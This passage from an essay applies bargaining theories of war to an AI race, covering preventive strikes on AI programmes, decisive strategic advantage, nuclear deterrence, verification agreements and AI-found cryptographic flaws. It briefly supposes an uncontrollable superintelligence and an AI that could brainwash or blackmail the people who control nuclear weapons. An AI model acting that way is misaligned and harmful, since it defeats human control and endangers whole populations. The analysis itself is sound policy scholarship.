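This argument applies in part to AI. An attack that destroyed data centres and chip factories would also destroy much of what the attacker might hope to gain. That loss would help restrain a state that wants those assets for itself, but it would do much less to restrain one that mainly fears what its rival would do with them.

States may also bargain over sources of power, such as AI chips. A concession then makes the other side stronger and able to demand more. Fearon found that this need not lead to war, because a rising state can advance in steps too small to give its rival a reason to fight. War becomes a danger when one more concession would cause a sudden jump in power. In Powell's version, if war destroys a fifth of the prize, war is certain only if the jump raises the other side's chance of winning by at least 0.25. A government might therefore permit many chip sales but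 refuse one that it thought would let its rival automate AI research.

### Doubts about the theory

Powell himself is unsure how often power shifts by this much. In his handbook chapter, he notes that a state facing a bad shock can usually offset part of it by moving money from civilian to military spending. The strongest statistical support he cites comes from American state politics. Parties that controlled a state's legislature but expected to lose it were more likely to strengthen the governor's veto over spending, to make it harder for their opponents to undo their policies. A few seats can change control of a legislature overnight, but Powell finds it much less clear what would shift power so quickly between armed rivals. He calls it an open question how important shifting power is as a cause of conflict.

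Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, raise a different difficulty. If a war begins because one side cannot make a credible promise, fighting has to remove that commitment problem before the war can end. In Powell's model, the problem is removed because the winner takes everything. Yet by their count, 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended without a total military victory. In their own model, which treats a war as a series of battles, a large and rapid shift in power is necessary for war but not sufficient, and states settle once fighting has destroyed so much that neither has enough to gain by continuing.

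This objection has some force against a preventive attack on an AI programme. In the example, B secures 4.8 because victory settles the matter permanently. If sabotage set A back by two years, B would face the same choice again once A had rebuilt, perhaps with better-protected data centres and a more hostile government. A limited attack is less destructive than a war but also achieves less. It makes most sense for a state that expects to use the extra time to catch up, or to negotiate limits while the two sides are still roughly equal.

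### When the rising state gains a decisive strategic advantage

In ordinary diplomacy, a state that breaks a treaty risks retaliation, lost trade and partners who refuse to sign anything else. These risks make many promises between states believable. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would, by definition, face no state or coalition that could punish it this way, so it might still keep its word, but only by choice.

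Superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field, is the usual candidate for producing such an advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the technology as a way to speed up all later military innovation, and suggests that its sole owner might overwhelm other countries as the Conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. The paper warns that this prospect could tempt leaders into preventive action, and gives two precedents from the early nuclear age. Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes to stop the rise of the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

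A decisive advantage would also give B more reason to fight now. In the original example, B has some protection because war destroys as much next year as it does today. Even when B's chance of winning has fallen to 0.1, A would rather leave it a share worth up to 2.8 than fight. Suppose instead that superintelligence lets A impose its will with certainty and without losses. A could then take the entire future, worth 9 today, and the most it could credibly leave B would be this year's income of 1. B would fight now even if war destroyed four-fifths of the prize, since a 0.6 chance of winning the remainder would still be worth 1.2. If B also feared for its survival as a state, it might accept worse odds.

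*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might convince a rival government that it would not use such an advantage to threaten the rival's survival, which the paper calls "trampling". One standard method is to tie one's own hands by making a public promise that would be damaging to break. For the promise to reassure a rival, the damage from breaking it has to exceed what even an aggressive American government would expect to gain by trampling. Otherwise such a government could pretend to be restrained until it had the advantage.

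Patell and Guest doubt that a loss of reputation could be this large a penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States appeared to benefit. Governments hold one another to account through repeated dealings, but they might be unable to do this to a state with a decisive advantage. A financial penalty might also fail to deter, because a sum that is enormous today could be trivial after AI had greatly increased the country's wealth.

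Powell's model leaves out a further difficulty because it assumes that states want the same things throughout. Real governments change their leaders, and leaders can change their minds as their power grows. A rival may believe that the present American government does not want to dominate anyone and still doubt what a later one would want. Evidence of good intentions now would do little to remove that doubt, because the officials whose intentions matter may not have taken office yet, and none of them will have held so much power before.

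### What has to be true of the lead

This argument applies only if an AI lead grows large before others can respond, lasts long enough to be useful, and gives its holder real power to coerce. Each of these conditions can be disputed.

The usual reason to expect rapid growth is that AI can help build better AI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe how each generation of systems could speed up work on the next, which researchers call an "intelligence explosion". They think the crucial role that AI coding agents now play in AI engineering may be an early stage of it. If progress does accelerate this way, a lead of a few months could grow until no rival could catch up.

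Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that only a very sudden leap would give one state a decisive military advantage. If AI improved gradually, its benefits would spread across borders and other states would keep up through their own projects. They would also see a growing lead in time to stop it by espionage or force. If this is right, lasting dominance is less likely, but the transition need not be peaceful, because a preventive attack is one of the things that would prevent dominance. Similarly, in the three-year example, a slower shift gives the rising state more time to pay its rival but also gives the rival more time to choose when to strike.

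Theft might shorten any lead. Katzke and Futerman point out that the Manhattan Project leaked important secrets to the Soviet Union, and that a state could copy years of work by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. They argue that if rivals can steal an American project's results, the United States will not stay ahead for long, and if rivals cannot, they have more reason to attack.

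Patell and Guest think that a temporary lead would make reassurance easier, because American restraint would have to last only until others caught up. This is plausible if an advantage takes years to exploit. In Powell's model, however, a state can exploit its superior strength in a single year, because if it wins a war during that year, it keeps the prize permanently. A short lead should reassure a rival less the faster the leader could do something irreversible with it.

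A state also has to turn its lead in AI into military or political power. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues observe that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement, production and implementation, which limits how much AI can speed up economic growth. The same delays could slow its effect on military strength. Katzke and Futerman accept that a decisive advantage over a nuclear power would require a way to defeat its ability to retaliate. Fearon doubts that AI could provide one. A company's lead might not belong to its government, although rivals may assume that it does. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

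A preventive attack depends on what the declining state believes, so even an imagined lead can be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make governments quick to use force in a crisis. They quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which a worried rival could read as confirming its fears. They also judge that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, so the fear may not be as strong in Beijing as the theory requires.

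Uncertainty about all this can make peace more likely. Suppose B is unsure whether its chance of winning will fall to 0.1 or stay at 0.6. In the original example, it fights only if it thinks the fall is more than about 64% likely. Patell and Guest point out that a rival might doubt whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use one to trample others. If B gave each of these an 80% probability, assuming the ones before it held, the probability of all three would be 51%, and B would wait. Better information could then reassure B, if it showed that American progress had stalled, or give it a reason to attack, if it proved that a decisive advantage was a year away.

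### Agreeing not to build it

If a dominant state cannot bind itself, its rivals have reason to seek an agreement that stops any state from becoming dominant. Katzke and Futerman believe such an agreement is achievable. Those who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would confer a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue from the same premises that a race could provoke a war. It could also produce a system that nobody can control, since a leap fast enough to overwhelm every other military would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. And whoever did control the system would hold enough power at home to threaten democracy.

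Katzke and Futerman say that if states recognise these dangers, they face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back than race as long as it expects the other to hold back too. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that is sure its rival will hold back does the same, because 10 is better than 2, but if it is sure its rival will race, it races as well, because 1 is better than 0.

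With these numbers, if q is the probability that the other state will hold back, holding back is worth 10q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is therefore the better choice whenever q is above one-ninth, or about 11%. Even imperfect monitoring could give each state that much confidence. Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic about monitoring, because they expect a superintelligence project to need huge data centres that other countries could see, and to be distinguishable from most civilian AI work.

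The conclusion depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If a government valued sole possession of superintelligence at 12, it would race even if it were certain that its rival would not. This would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a race between them. Advocates of a race tend to think that the winner could control the technology and would use it well. Katzke and Futerman's table also gives both states the same payoffs, but a state with a clear lead has more reason to expect to win, so it gives up more by stopping.

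A state that greatly fears a technology may still build it if it fears its rival more. In one hypothetical example, the United States estimates a 10% risk of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers Chinese dominance at least as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. An agreement would change that decision only if it cut the chance of China building one to below 10%.

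Katzke and Futerman accept that no realistic promise between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake, so they rely on verification, which leaves the payoffs unchanged but lets each side see what the other is doing. Verification can work for a promise not to build superintelligence because the balance of power stays roughly the same while both sides comply. If one side cheats, the other can still respond by resuming its own project or by using force. It has to respond before the cheater gains a decisive advantage, so the strength of the agreement depends on how long before that point the cheating becomes visible.

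## The case that nuclear weapons keep the AI power shift small

The smaller the shift in power, the less serious the commitment problem. If an AI lead did little to help one nuclear-armed state conquer or coerce another, the state falling behind would have less reason to attack, and the leader would gain less by breaking a deal. Fearon, who set out the two obstacles to agreement in 1995, takes this view in a chapter of the 2025 volume by Kreps and colleagues. He expects AI to greatly affect armies and economies but doubts that it will free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation, so he sees no good case for an all-out race or for striking first.

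On his account, nuclear weapons changed world politics because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. AI could undo this by letting a state either destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival fired them or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

### Destroying every weapon at once

A major nuclear power can keep weapons on submarines, on mobile launchers and on bombers that it hides or keeps in the air. An attacker would have to find and destroy all of them at about the same time. AI might be very good at combining sensor data, but the sensors, missiles and crews would also have to work as planned, through thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse against the real target. Fearon does not see how any AI could reliably estimate the attack's chance of success.

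Suppose an attack has 1,000 steps that must all work, and each step fails independently of the others. The attack succeeds about 37% of the time if each step works 99.9% of the time, and about 90% of the time if each works 99.99% of the time. An attacker would struggle to tell these two cases apart without a full test. A real attack could survive some minor failures, but a single software error could also ruin many steps at once.

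The defender can make the attacker's task harder by adding decoys or by choosing its movements with a coin toss, which no AI can predict. If AI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. Fearon also cites the researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining all the sensor data may be too hard for any computer.

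A cyberattack might disarm a rival without destroying anything. But if it only cut communications, the effect would be temporary, and the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the target recovered. Fearon accepts that sabotage of the weapons themselves could last longer. But states already keep their nuclear systems partly disconnected from outside networks, and he thinks they could isolate them much more strictly.

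### Stopping every weapon from arriving

Fearon considers perfect missile defence even harder than a disarming strike. Some missiles can change course unpredictably in flight, and decoys can multiply the number of objects a defender has to track.

Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver nuclear weapons. Smugglers bring huge volumes of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and a state could move small nuclear devices in the same way. Ukraine showed that smuggling weapons can work against a major military power when it hid drones deep inside Russia and used them to attack airfields. A state could also release nuclear-armed underwater vehicles near an enemy's ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

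Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons, though he suspects that nuclear security would then be among the lesser worries. He objects to arguments that assume AI could do anything the laws of physics permit, because no policy could protect against every threat people can imagine under that assumption. Racing to get such powers first would also make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with them.

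Rendall and colleagues suggest that people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair objection to Fearon's list of countermeasures, which covers only attacks people have thought of. It has less force against limits that do not depend on intelligence, such as the impossibility of predicting a coin toss before it happens.

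### From wrestling to bidding

If neither way of escaping retaliation works, relative strength matters less in a conflict between nuclear states than in a conventional war. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent.

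Suppose two states would each lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. The larger state demands that the smaller one's leaders give up power, which they would count as a loss of 500. The larger state would lose 50 by dropping the demand. Assume that when one state stands firm, the other backs down unless war breaks out first. Each state will then accept any risk of war that gives it a smaller expected loss than giving in. The smaller state will accept a risk of up to 50%, and the larger one up to 5%.

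The number of tanks each side has does not affect this calculation, and missile defence would have to be very good to change the result. If AI halved the damage that the larger state would suffer, that state would accept a risk of up to 10%, still far below the smaller state's 50%. AI would have to prevent nine-tenths of the damage for the larger state to accept as much risk as the smaller one.

Fearon's example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of the United States' population, and a tiny economy compared with theirs. In the past, such a country would have needed a powerful ally to survive a determined attack, but he argues that its nuclear weapons now make it quite secure without one. The United States has thousands more warheads, yet it has not been able to make North Korea stop its weapons programme. Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth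 from AI would not let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

North Korea is an imperfect test because, as Fearon notes, it can also bombard Seoul with conventional missiles, and nobody invaded it between the 1953 armistice and its first nuclear test in 2006. The case is better evidence that a much richer country can fail to coerce a nuclear state than that nuclear weapons alone have kept North Korea safe.

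### A floor under what the weaker state can keep

Fearon does not put this argument in terms of Powell's model, but it applies there too. In that model, preventive war requires a large fall in what the declining state could secure later. A deterrent that survives an attack limits that fall, because the rising state cannot push its rival below the minimum that the deterrent protects.

In the earlier example, B could get 4.8 by fighting now, while superintelligence would let A take the whole future and leave B only this year's income of 1. Suppose instead that B's nuclear weapons protect half of what the two states are bargaining over, such as B's core territory and the survival of its government. A can still take the other half of the future, but B keeps 4.5 of the 9 that the future is worth today. With this year's income, B can get up to 5.5 from peace, which is more than the 4.8 from fighting,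 so a deal is possible. For that to hold, the weapons must protect at least about 42% of what is at stake.

A's nuclear weapons help too, because they make attacking now less attractive to B. If a war would destroy three-fifths of the prize instead of one-fifth, fighting would be worth only 2.4 to B. Protecting about 16% of the future would then be enough.

B also does not have to trust A for this protection, because B can build, hide and maintain its own weapons. Inspectors can tell B that A is complying today, but B's nuclear-armed submarines still give A a reason not to threaten B's survival after A has pulled ahead in AI.

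But nuclear weapons protect some interests much better than others. A government can credibly threaten to run nuclear risks to prevent an invasion, but a threat to do so over a rival's AI chip sales or a share of its AI profits would hardly be credible. So B's nuclear weapons could deter A from invading without stopping A from breaking a promise to share AI's benefits. The commitment problem would remain for that promise, but losing those benefits would give B a much weaker reason to start a war than fear of invasion would.

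If Fearon is right, the United States and China would also have more to gain from working together against other dangers. He expects AI's worst effects on security to come from individuals and small groups that use it to make biological or chemical weapons. The two countries could share an interest in preventing this, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. He warns that an agreement on AI would be much harder to monitor than one on nuclear weapons, because the same AI tools could bring enormous benefits to science.

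### What the deterrent does not cover

Fearon limits his claim to the vital interests of nuclear states. He accepts that the first states to use AI well on the battlefield might seize territory that a nuclear rival considers marginal, as early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. In the auction example, if two states both valued an island at 50, each would accept a 5% risk of nuclear war over it. If defences halved one side's losses in such a war, that side could accept a higher risk and outbid the other.

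Taiwan is the most worrying case. Fearon thinks that better AI targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on the island. However, he expects AI to favour defenders in general, because attackers expose themselves when they cross ground. He also thinks that fear of hidden cyber intrusions could discourage both sides from starting complicated operations. But if one side alone could clear its own systems of intruders while disabling the other side's systems, it might gain a large temporary advantage.

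An AI lead could cause the kind of rapid shift in power that Powell describes if the threatened state has neither nuclear weapons nor the protection of a nuclear ally. That state might try to build a nuclear weapon, and its rival would then have a reason to attack before it succeeded.

Even between nuclear powers, preserving deterrence could be dangerous. If AI made existing forces easier to destroy, states might hide warheads in each other's territory or programme missiles in advance so that they needed no further contact after launch. Fearon calls programming missiles this way dangerous and compares it to *Dr. Strangelove*, the film in which an automatic system ends the world. Rendall and colleagues worry that weaker states that are falling further behind might hand launch decisions to AI. They cite the "dead hand", a Soviet system for automating launch decisions, as a precedent.

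AI could also weaken a deterrent for a time before its owner repairs it. Fearon thinks a planned attack during this period is unlikely, because the attacker would face the same untestable odds and would seldom have enough to gain. He is more worried about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. The two states would then be much like the gunslingers, with fewer divisions that both could accept.

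### When leaders fear an attack that would not work

Karl Mueller, a political scientist who also contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends less on what AI can do than on what leaders believe it can do. He cites Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders could feel similarly desperate if they expected to lose the race to AGI decisively.

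Fearon gives leaders good reasons to believe that their deterrent will survive, but they may not accept those reasons, especially when AI companies tell them otherwise. This limits what his argument can predict. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military potential of AGI, but he doubts that the American government could do much to lower expectations, because companies attract investment by raising them.

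A mistaken fear is easier to remedy than a real shift in power, since a government can inspect and strengthen its own forces without relying on its rival. But it cannot test its defences against a method it does not know about. Rendall and colleagues point out that cyberattacks might secretly compromise one side before a confrontation, so that both sides go to war expecting to do well.

Neither Mueller nor Rendall and colleagues think fear would inevitably lead to war. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, copy the results through espionage and try to make better use of them. He also expects leaders to avoid risks they know are large. Rendall and colleagues think many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine either country going to war over apparently harmless research by a nuclear-armed rival.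 But they think a government might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They think this is most likely if the rival's AI is clearly improving itself very quickly.

Smaller attacks are harder to deter. A state could hack a model, sabotage a power supply or assassinate researchers. The victim would be unlikely to threaten nuclear war in response, and might not even know whom to blame. Mueller notes that threatening to damage the attacker's AI programme in return may not help, because a state that is losing the race could be glad to sacrifice its weaker programme to set back the leader's stronger one. Nuclear weapons might therefore prevent an invasion but do little to prevent a secret campaign against data centres and the people who run them.

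The obvious remedies also conflict. A country that protects its AI programme thoroughly leaves its rival less hope of stopping it by force, but may also make the rival feel more threatened. Mueller discusses deliberately leaving data centres vulnerable to reassure a rival. This would be difficult in the United States, where private companies own most of them and there are many to attack. He prefers measures that reduce one side's fear without adding to the other's, such as better ways of tracing cyberattacks.

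### The cryptography discoveries of December 2026

A deterrent also depends on orders reaching the weapons. Some orders have to travel by radio, and Fearon expects that states could protect them with strong encryption combined with printed tables of random codes. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) announced weaknesses that they had found separately while testing unreleased models. These weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always been there, which is a reason to re-examine Fearon's premise.

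The companies said that the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect America's newer "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. The National Security Agency (NSA) had already urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move to these standards faster. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the NSA told operators in its guidance to remove several widely used methods. The agency did not say in the guidance that anyone had broken these methods, and none of them were approved for national security systems.

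Neither the companies nor the NSA named the affected algorithms. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that, after a briefing, Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that the problem covered anything using RSA or elliptic curves. These public-key methods let two parties communicate securely without first sharing a secret key.

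A navy can give its submarines secret keys before they sail, so it can reach them using a shared-key cipher such as AES and does not need public-key methods. AI has made some progress against such ciphers too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack on a simplified version of AES, though the attack did not affect any system in use.

Printed tables of random numbers can be safer still. If an order is the digit 7 and the next number in the table is 5, the sender adds them, drops the ten and transmits 2. Someone who intercepts the 2 learns nothing about the order, because any digit could have produced it with a different number from the table. If the numbers are truly random and secret, and the navy uses each only once, no mathematical discovery can break the code. The navy also needs to prove that an order is genuine, and it can use other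 secret codes from the table to do so. An enemy could still jam the radio, steal the tables or bribe an officer.

The announcement shows that AI can find flaws that human experts had missed in widely used systems. A government should now have less confidence in a system if the main reason to trust it is that nobody has broken it yet. The announcement does not show that AI can break into nuclear command, and it is no evidence about whether AI can find submarines.

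It also supports Mueller's point about belief. On 3 December, experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the companies confirmed two days later that they had found real weaknesses, at the end of a week in which conflicting warnings rattled markets. A foreign government that wanted to know whether its military systems were safe had to judge from public statements that left out both the algorithms and the methods.

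Fearon expects defenders to find countermeasures, and in this case replacements for the weak methods already exist, but installing them takes longer. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, while an executive order of June 2026 gave federal agencies until 2035, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems. Until a state replaces a weak method, a rival that discovers the flaw first can exploit it in secret.

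## The case that the two obstacles cannot be separated

In Powell's model, state B goes to war even though it knows everything, because state A's power will grow fast whatever either side does. Real states seldom gain power that fast unless they choose to build something, and they can hide the project or decide against it. How much B has to fear then depends partly on facts that only A knows. A's aims matter in the same way, since B would need no binding promise if it knew that A would behave well. Some researchers therefore doubt that commitment problems and information problems can be treated separately.

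### A build-up that the rival can see

The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro made the argument about build-ups in 2014, and their Yale colleague Kocher explains it in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*. Economic growth alone rarely changes the balance of power fast enough to cause a war. Japan and Germany grew quickly in the 1980s, but neither built a powerful military or nuclear weapons, so the United States never saw them as security threats. Iran's economy is not catching up with America's, but a decision to build nuclear weapons would transform Iran's position. Such weapons take years to build, so a stronger state that sees the work begin can attack before it is finished. A weaker state that expects an attack will not start building.

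Suppose A can spend 20 on a new weapon that would let it take 40 from B next year. B can attack before then. If it does, B loses 10, A loses 30, and any weapon A is building is destroyed. A first decides whether to build, and B then decides whether to attack or wait.

If B can see what A is doing, B will attack a build-up, because it loses 10 by attacking and 40 by letting A finish. A would lose 50 in all if B attacked, so A does not build, and B has no reason to attack. A still cannot promise to leave B alone once A has the weapon, but this does no harm because A never gets the weapon.

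If B cannot see what A is doing, neither side can settle on a single course of action. A would build if B never attacked, and B would attack if A always built. But if B always attacked, A would save its money and B's attacks would be wasted. In the only stable outcome, A builds 25% of the time and B attacks 50% of the time. B then loses 10 on average whether it waits or attacks, and A's expected gain from building equals the cost of building. Because B attacks without knowing whether A has built, three-quarters of its attacks hit a state that has built nothing.

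This war would not happen if B had complete information. It also would not happen if some authority could stop A from using the weapon against B. By the usual tests, it is therefore both an information problem and a commitment problem.

Kocher's conclusion that the classic commitment problem cannot explain preventive war goes too far. B attacks on suspicion only because it could not trust an armed A to keep its promises. Powell's result still holds where power shifts without anyone choosing it, or where the declining state cannot deter a deliberate shift.

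### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro apply their argument to the American invasion of Iraq. Saddam Hussein had no active nuclear programme in 2003, but the Bush administration believed he did and went to war to stop it. On this reading, the invasion was like one of B's attacks on a state that has built nothing. Saddam could have avoided it by proving he had no programme, but Coe and Vaynman argue that he had reason to fear what inspectors would learn about his security.

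According to a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist David Lake thinks information and commitment problems cannot explain why the United States invaded Iraq and not some other country, because both problems are always present in world politics. He wants theories of war to take more account of how people actually make decisions.

Part of the answer, within the model, is that the attacker's losses differ from case to case. If B's losses from attacking were 50 instead of 10, B would not attack even if it were certain that A was building. The same post concludes that a preventive war against North Korea did not make sense in these terms. North Korea could retaliate by bombarding Seoul, while Iraq could do far less damage.

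Critics also dispute whether the Bush administration was uncertain at all. A reader who replied to Kocher cited reports that the CIA had told the White House in 2002 that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. Kocher answered that officials might have suspected a double agent or found other evidence more convincing. Lake, by contrast, argued that everyone in the administration was sure Iraq was developing such weapons.

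Lake's objection is the harder one to answer within the theory. In the example, B weighs the odds and attacks even though it thinks A has probably built nothing. Officials who feel certain on weak evidence are not weighing the odds in this way, and they may explain away a clean inspection report. Iraq is good evidence that outsiders can mistake an abandoned programme for a hidden one, but weaker evidence that the invasion was a rational response to uncertainty.

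### Whether anyone could deter an AI build-up

Debs and Monteiro's argument requires a declining state that can see the build-up in time and would lose less by attacking than by accepting the power shift. Data centres are easy to see, but American companies have built them openly and on a very large scale, apparently without fear that China will attack. They may be right, because the United States was far stronger than Iraq, whereas China would be attacking a stronger country that has nuclear weapons. If B would lose more by attacking than from the power shift, A will go ahead even when B can watch every stage of the build-up, and B will lose the 40 without a war.

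An open build-up could still lead to war if A misjudged B. Suppose B would lose 50 by attacking. It would accept a shift in power that made it lose 40 but fight to prevent one that made it lose 80. If A continues because it thinks B is bluffing, the war results from private information about resolve, even though nobody has hidden any chips.

Commercial profit also makes a build-up harder to deter. In the example where B cannot see what A is doing, a 50% chance of attack is enough to deter A from building. If the weapon earned A 30 in sales, the chance of attack would have to be about 71%. A government that took the threat of attack seriously would also need to restrain companies that had invested for their own reasons.

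In this respect, AI is more like the economic growth that Debs and Monteiro thought fairly harmless. But Japan in the 1980s would have needed years of visible military construction to turn its wealth into force, whereas a data centre that serves customers can also train a model for cyberattacks and would look much the same from outside. A rival may know that the United States is building data centres without knowing what they are for. The theory fits a secret military project inside an open commercial one much better than it fits the commercial build-up as a whole.

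Kocher thought the argument should calm fears of an American preventive war against China. China had been a nuclear power since 1964, and the main danger he saw was an attempt to build a navy with global reach. The United States could easily observe such an attempt, and it would take decades to produce an advantage. AI could give much less warning than a navy, so his reassurance does not apply to AI.

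### What a rival would give to know

A reader of Kocher's post pointed out that a united, nuclear-armed European Union would trouble the United States much less than other powers of similar strength would. States worry about another power's strength mainly because of how they expect that power to use it.

In Patell and Guest's model, state A will soon gain a decisive strategic advantage over state B. A is either restrained, meaning it would gain nothing by trampling B, or aggressive, and only A knows which. B can start a preventive conflict before A gains the advantage. Suppose B would lose 100 if trampled, and each side would lose 20 in a conflict. B will then wait if it puts the chance that A is aggressive at 20% or less.

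If B knew that A was restrained, it would wait even without a treaty or a penalty for breaking one. Patell and Guest note that preventive conflict would then be purely an information problem. Powell's model excludes this case because its rising state always takes what it can get. Learning A's aims would also prevent conflict only if A were restrained, since B would attack at once if it learned that A was aggressive.

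A restrained A would therefore like to prove that it is restrained, but it cannot do so by spending money. A restrained A would pay up to 20 to avoid a conflict that costs 20. An aggressive A that expected to gain 60 by trampling B would pay up to 80, because peace now also gives it the chance to trample B later. An aggressive A would pay any sum that a restrained A would, so B learns nothing from the payment. Spending can signal resolve, by contrast, because the state that cares more about a dispute will pay more to mobilise troops.

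Spreading the payments over time does not solve this, because an aggressive state will keep paying until it has its advantage. If the penalty for trampling were more than 60, both kinds of state would make the promise and keep it. B would be safe without finding out which kind it faced, because the penalty would change A's incentives.

Patell and Guest find one exception. An aggressive government might be so afraid of leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because its rival could catch up, that it would rather fight now than accept a penalty that took the option away. It would then refuse to make the promise, which would reveal its aims. With the same numbers, the penalty must be at least 80, and the government must fear inaction at least as much as conflict. B would then know whether to trust A, but if A were aggressive, they would go to war.

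### Aims that do not exist yet

Even complete knowledge of the present American government might not be enough, because of what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem and the type shift problem.

The power shift problem is that a government's present conduct shows only how it behaves while other states can still resist it. A government that has respected its neighbours for decades may have done so out of principle or because it feared the consequences of breaking the rules. Its record is consistent with both motives, but they would lead to very different behaviour once those consequences disappeared.

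The type shift problem is that a government's aims may change. With the numbers above, even if B is certain that A's present government is restrained, it will attack if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that A will have become aggressive by the time A gains the advantage. Suppose each change of government carries a 10% chance of this. B would not attack if it expected two changes before then, because the total chance would be 19%, but it would attack if it expected three, which would raise the chance to 27%.

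Changes of government weaken the claim that hidden aims make the whole difficulty an information problem. The present government could reveal its own intentions, but nobody knows what a government elected in eight years will want. The present government could reduce the risk that a later one has different aims only by limiting what its successors can do, which is a commitment problem.

Some ordinary political measures could help a little with both information and commitment problems. Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, although nobody can be sure how they would act with far more power. Regular diplomacy could renew assurances as governments change and let Washington find out whether its rivals believed them. However, an aggressive government could give the same assurances, so they would be weak evidence of its intentions.

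Congress could also take a larger part in decisions to use force, so that a president who wanted to use it against a rival would have to overcome opposition at home. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required the president to consult Congress about significant armed conflicts, including combat operations by members of the armed forces that lasted more than a week. An attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and end much sooner, so a law with similar wording might not cover it.

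### When doubt keeps the peace

Patell and Guest argue that reassurance is easier when a rival doubts that a decisive advantage is possible or that the United States is on course to get one. In the example, if B is sure of both, A has to persuade it that the chance of being trampled is no more than 20%. If B thinks each has a 50% chance of being true, it sees only a 25% chance that A will gain the advantage. B will then wait even if it thinks there is an 80% chance that A would trample it after gaining the advantage. A needs far less trust from B in the second case, although A's intentions are the same.

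Learning more can remove the reason to wait. Suppose B sees an even chance that the advantage is possible, an even chance that A will get it if it is, and an even chance that A would then trample B. The chance of all three is 12.5%, which is too low for B to attack. Now suppose an experiment will settle whether the advantage is possible. If it is impossible, B has no reason to attack. If it is possible, the chance of being trampled doubles to 25%, and B attacks. The experiment therefore raises the chance of war from zero to 50%, even though nobody learns anything bad about A's intentions or progress.

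B would still want the result, because it reduces B's expected loss from 12.5 to 10 (nothing half the time and 20 the other half). B's intelligence services would therefore have good reason to look for an answer that makes war more likely, and A would have good reason to prevent them from finding it.

A rival has another reason to wait if it expects to learn more while it can still act. It loses that reason if it thinks the next evidence will arrive too late to act on, so a period of calm caused by doubt could end abruptly.

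A government that wants to reassure its rivals should therefore reveal its intentions while saying as little as possible about its capabilities, but this is hard. Patell and Guest consider changes to Special Access Programs, the American system for protecting the most secret military technology. Congress could, for example, receive fuller reports on weapons developed with AI. These reports could show that the government accepts limits on using the weapons, but they could also suggest to a rival that the weapons are nearly ready, which is one of the things the rival was unsure about.

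### Learning in the middle of a conflict

Even without a power shift, information does not always make peace more likely. Fey (2015), in *Learning to Fight*, models a state that does not know how likely it is to win a war. Before making a demand, it receives one imperfect piece of evidence, such as the result of a skirmish or a spy's report. If the two sides' combined losses from war would equal 20% of the prize, and every chance of winning from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the risk of war is 80% without the evidence. Good news lowers the risk to about 67%, but bad news raises it to 84%.

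After bad news, the state lowers its demand, from 90% of the prize to 70% if each side bears half the cost of war. But it also now thinks its opponent is probably stronger, and a stronger opponent is more likely to refuse even the smaller demand. The average risk after one piece of evidence is about 76%, so learning still helps on balance in this case, though any particular discovery may not.

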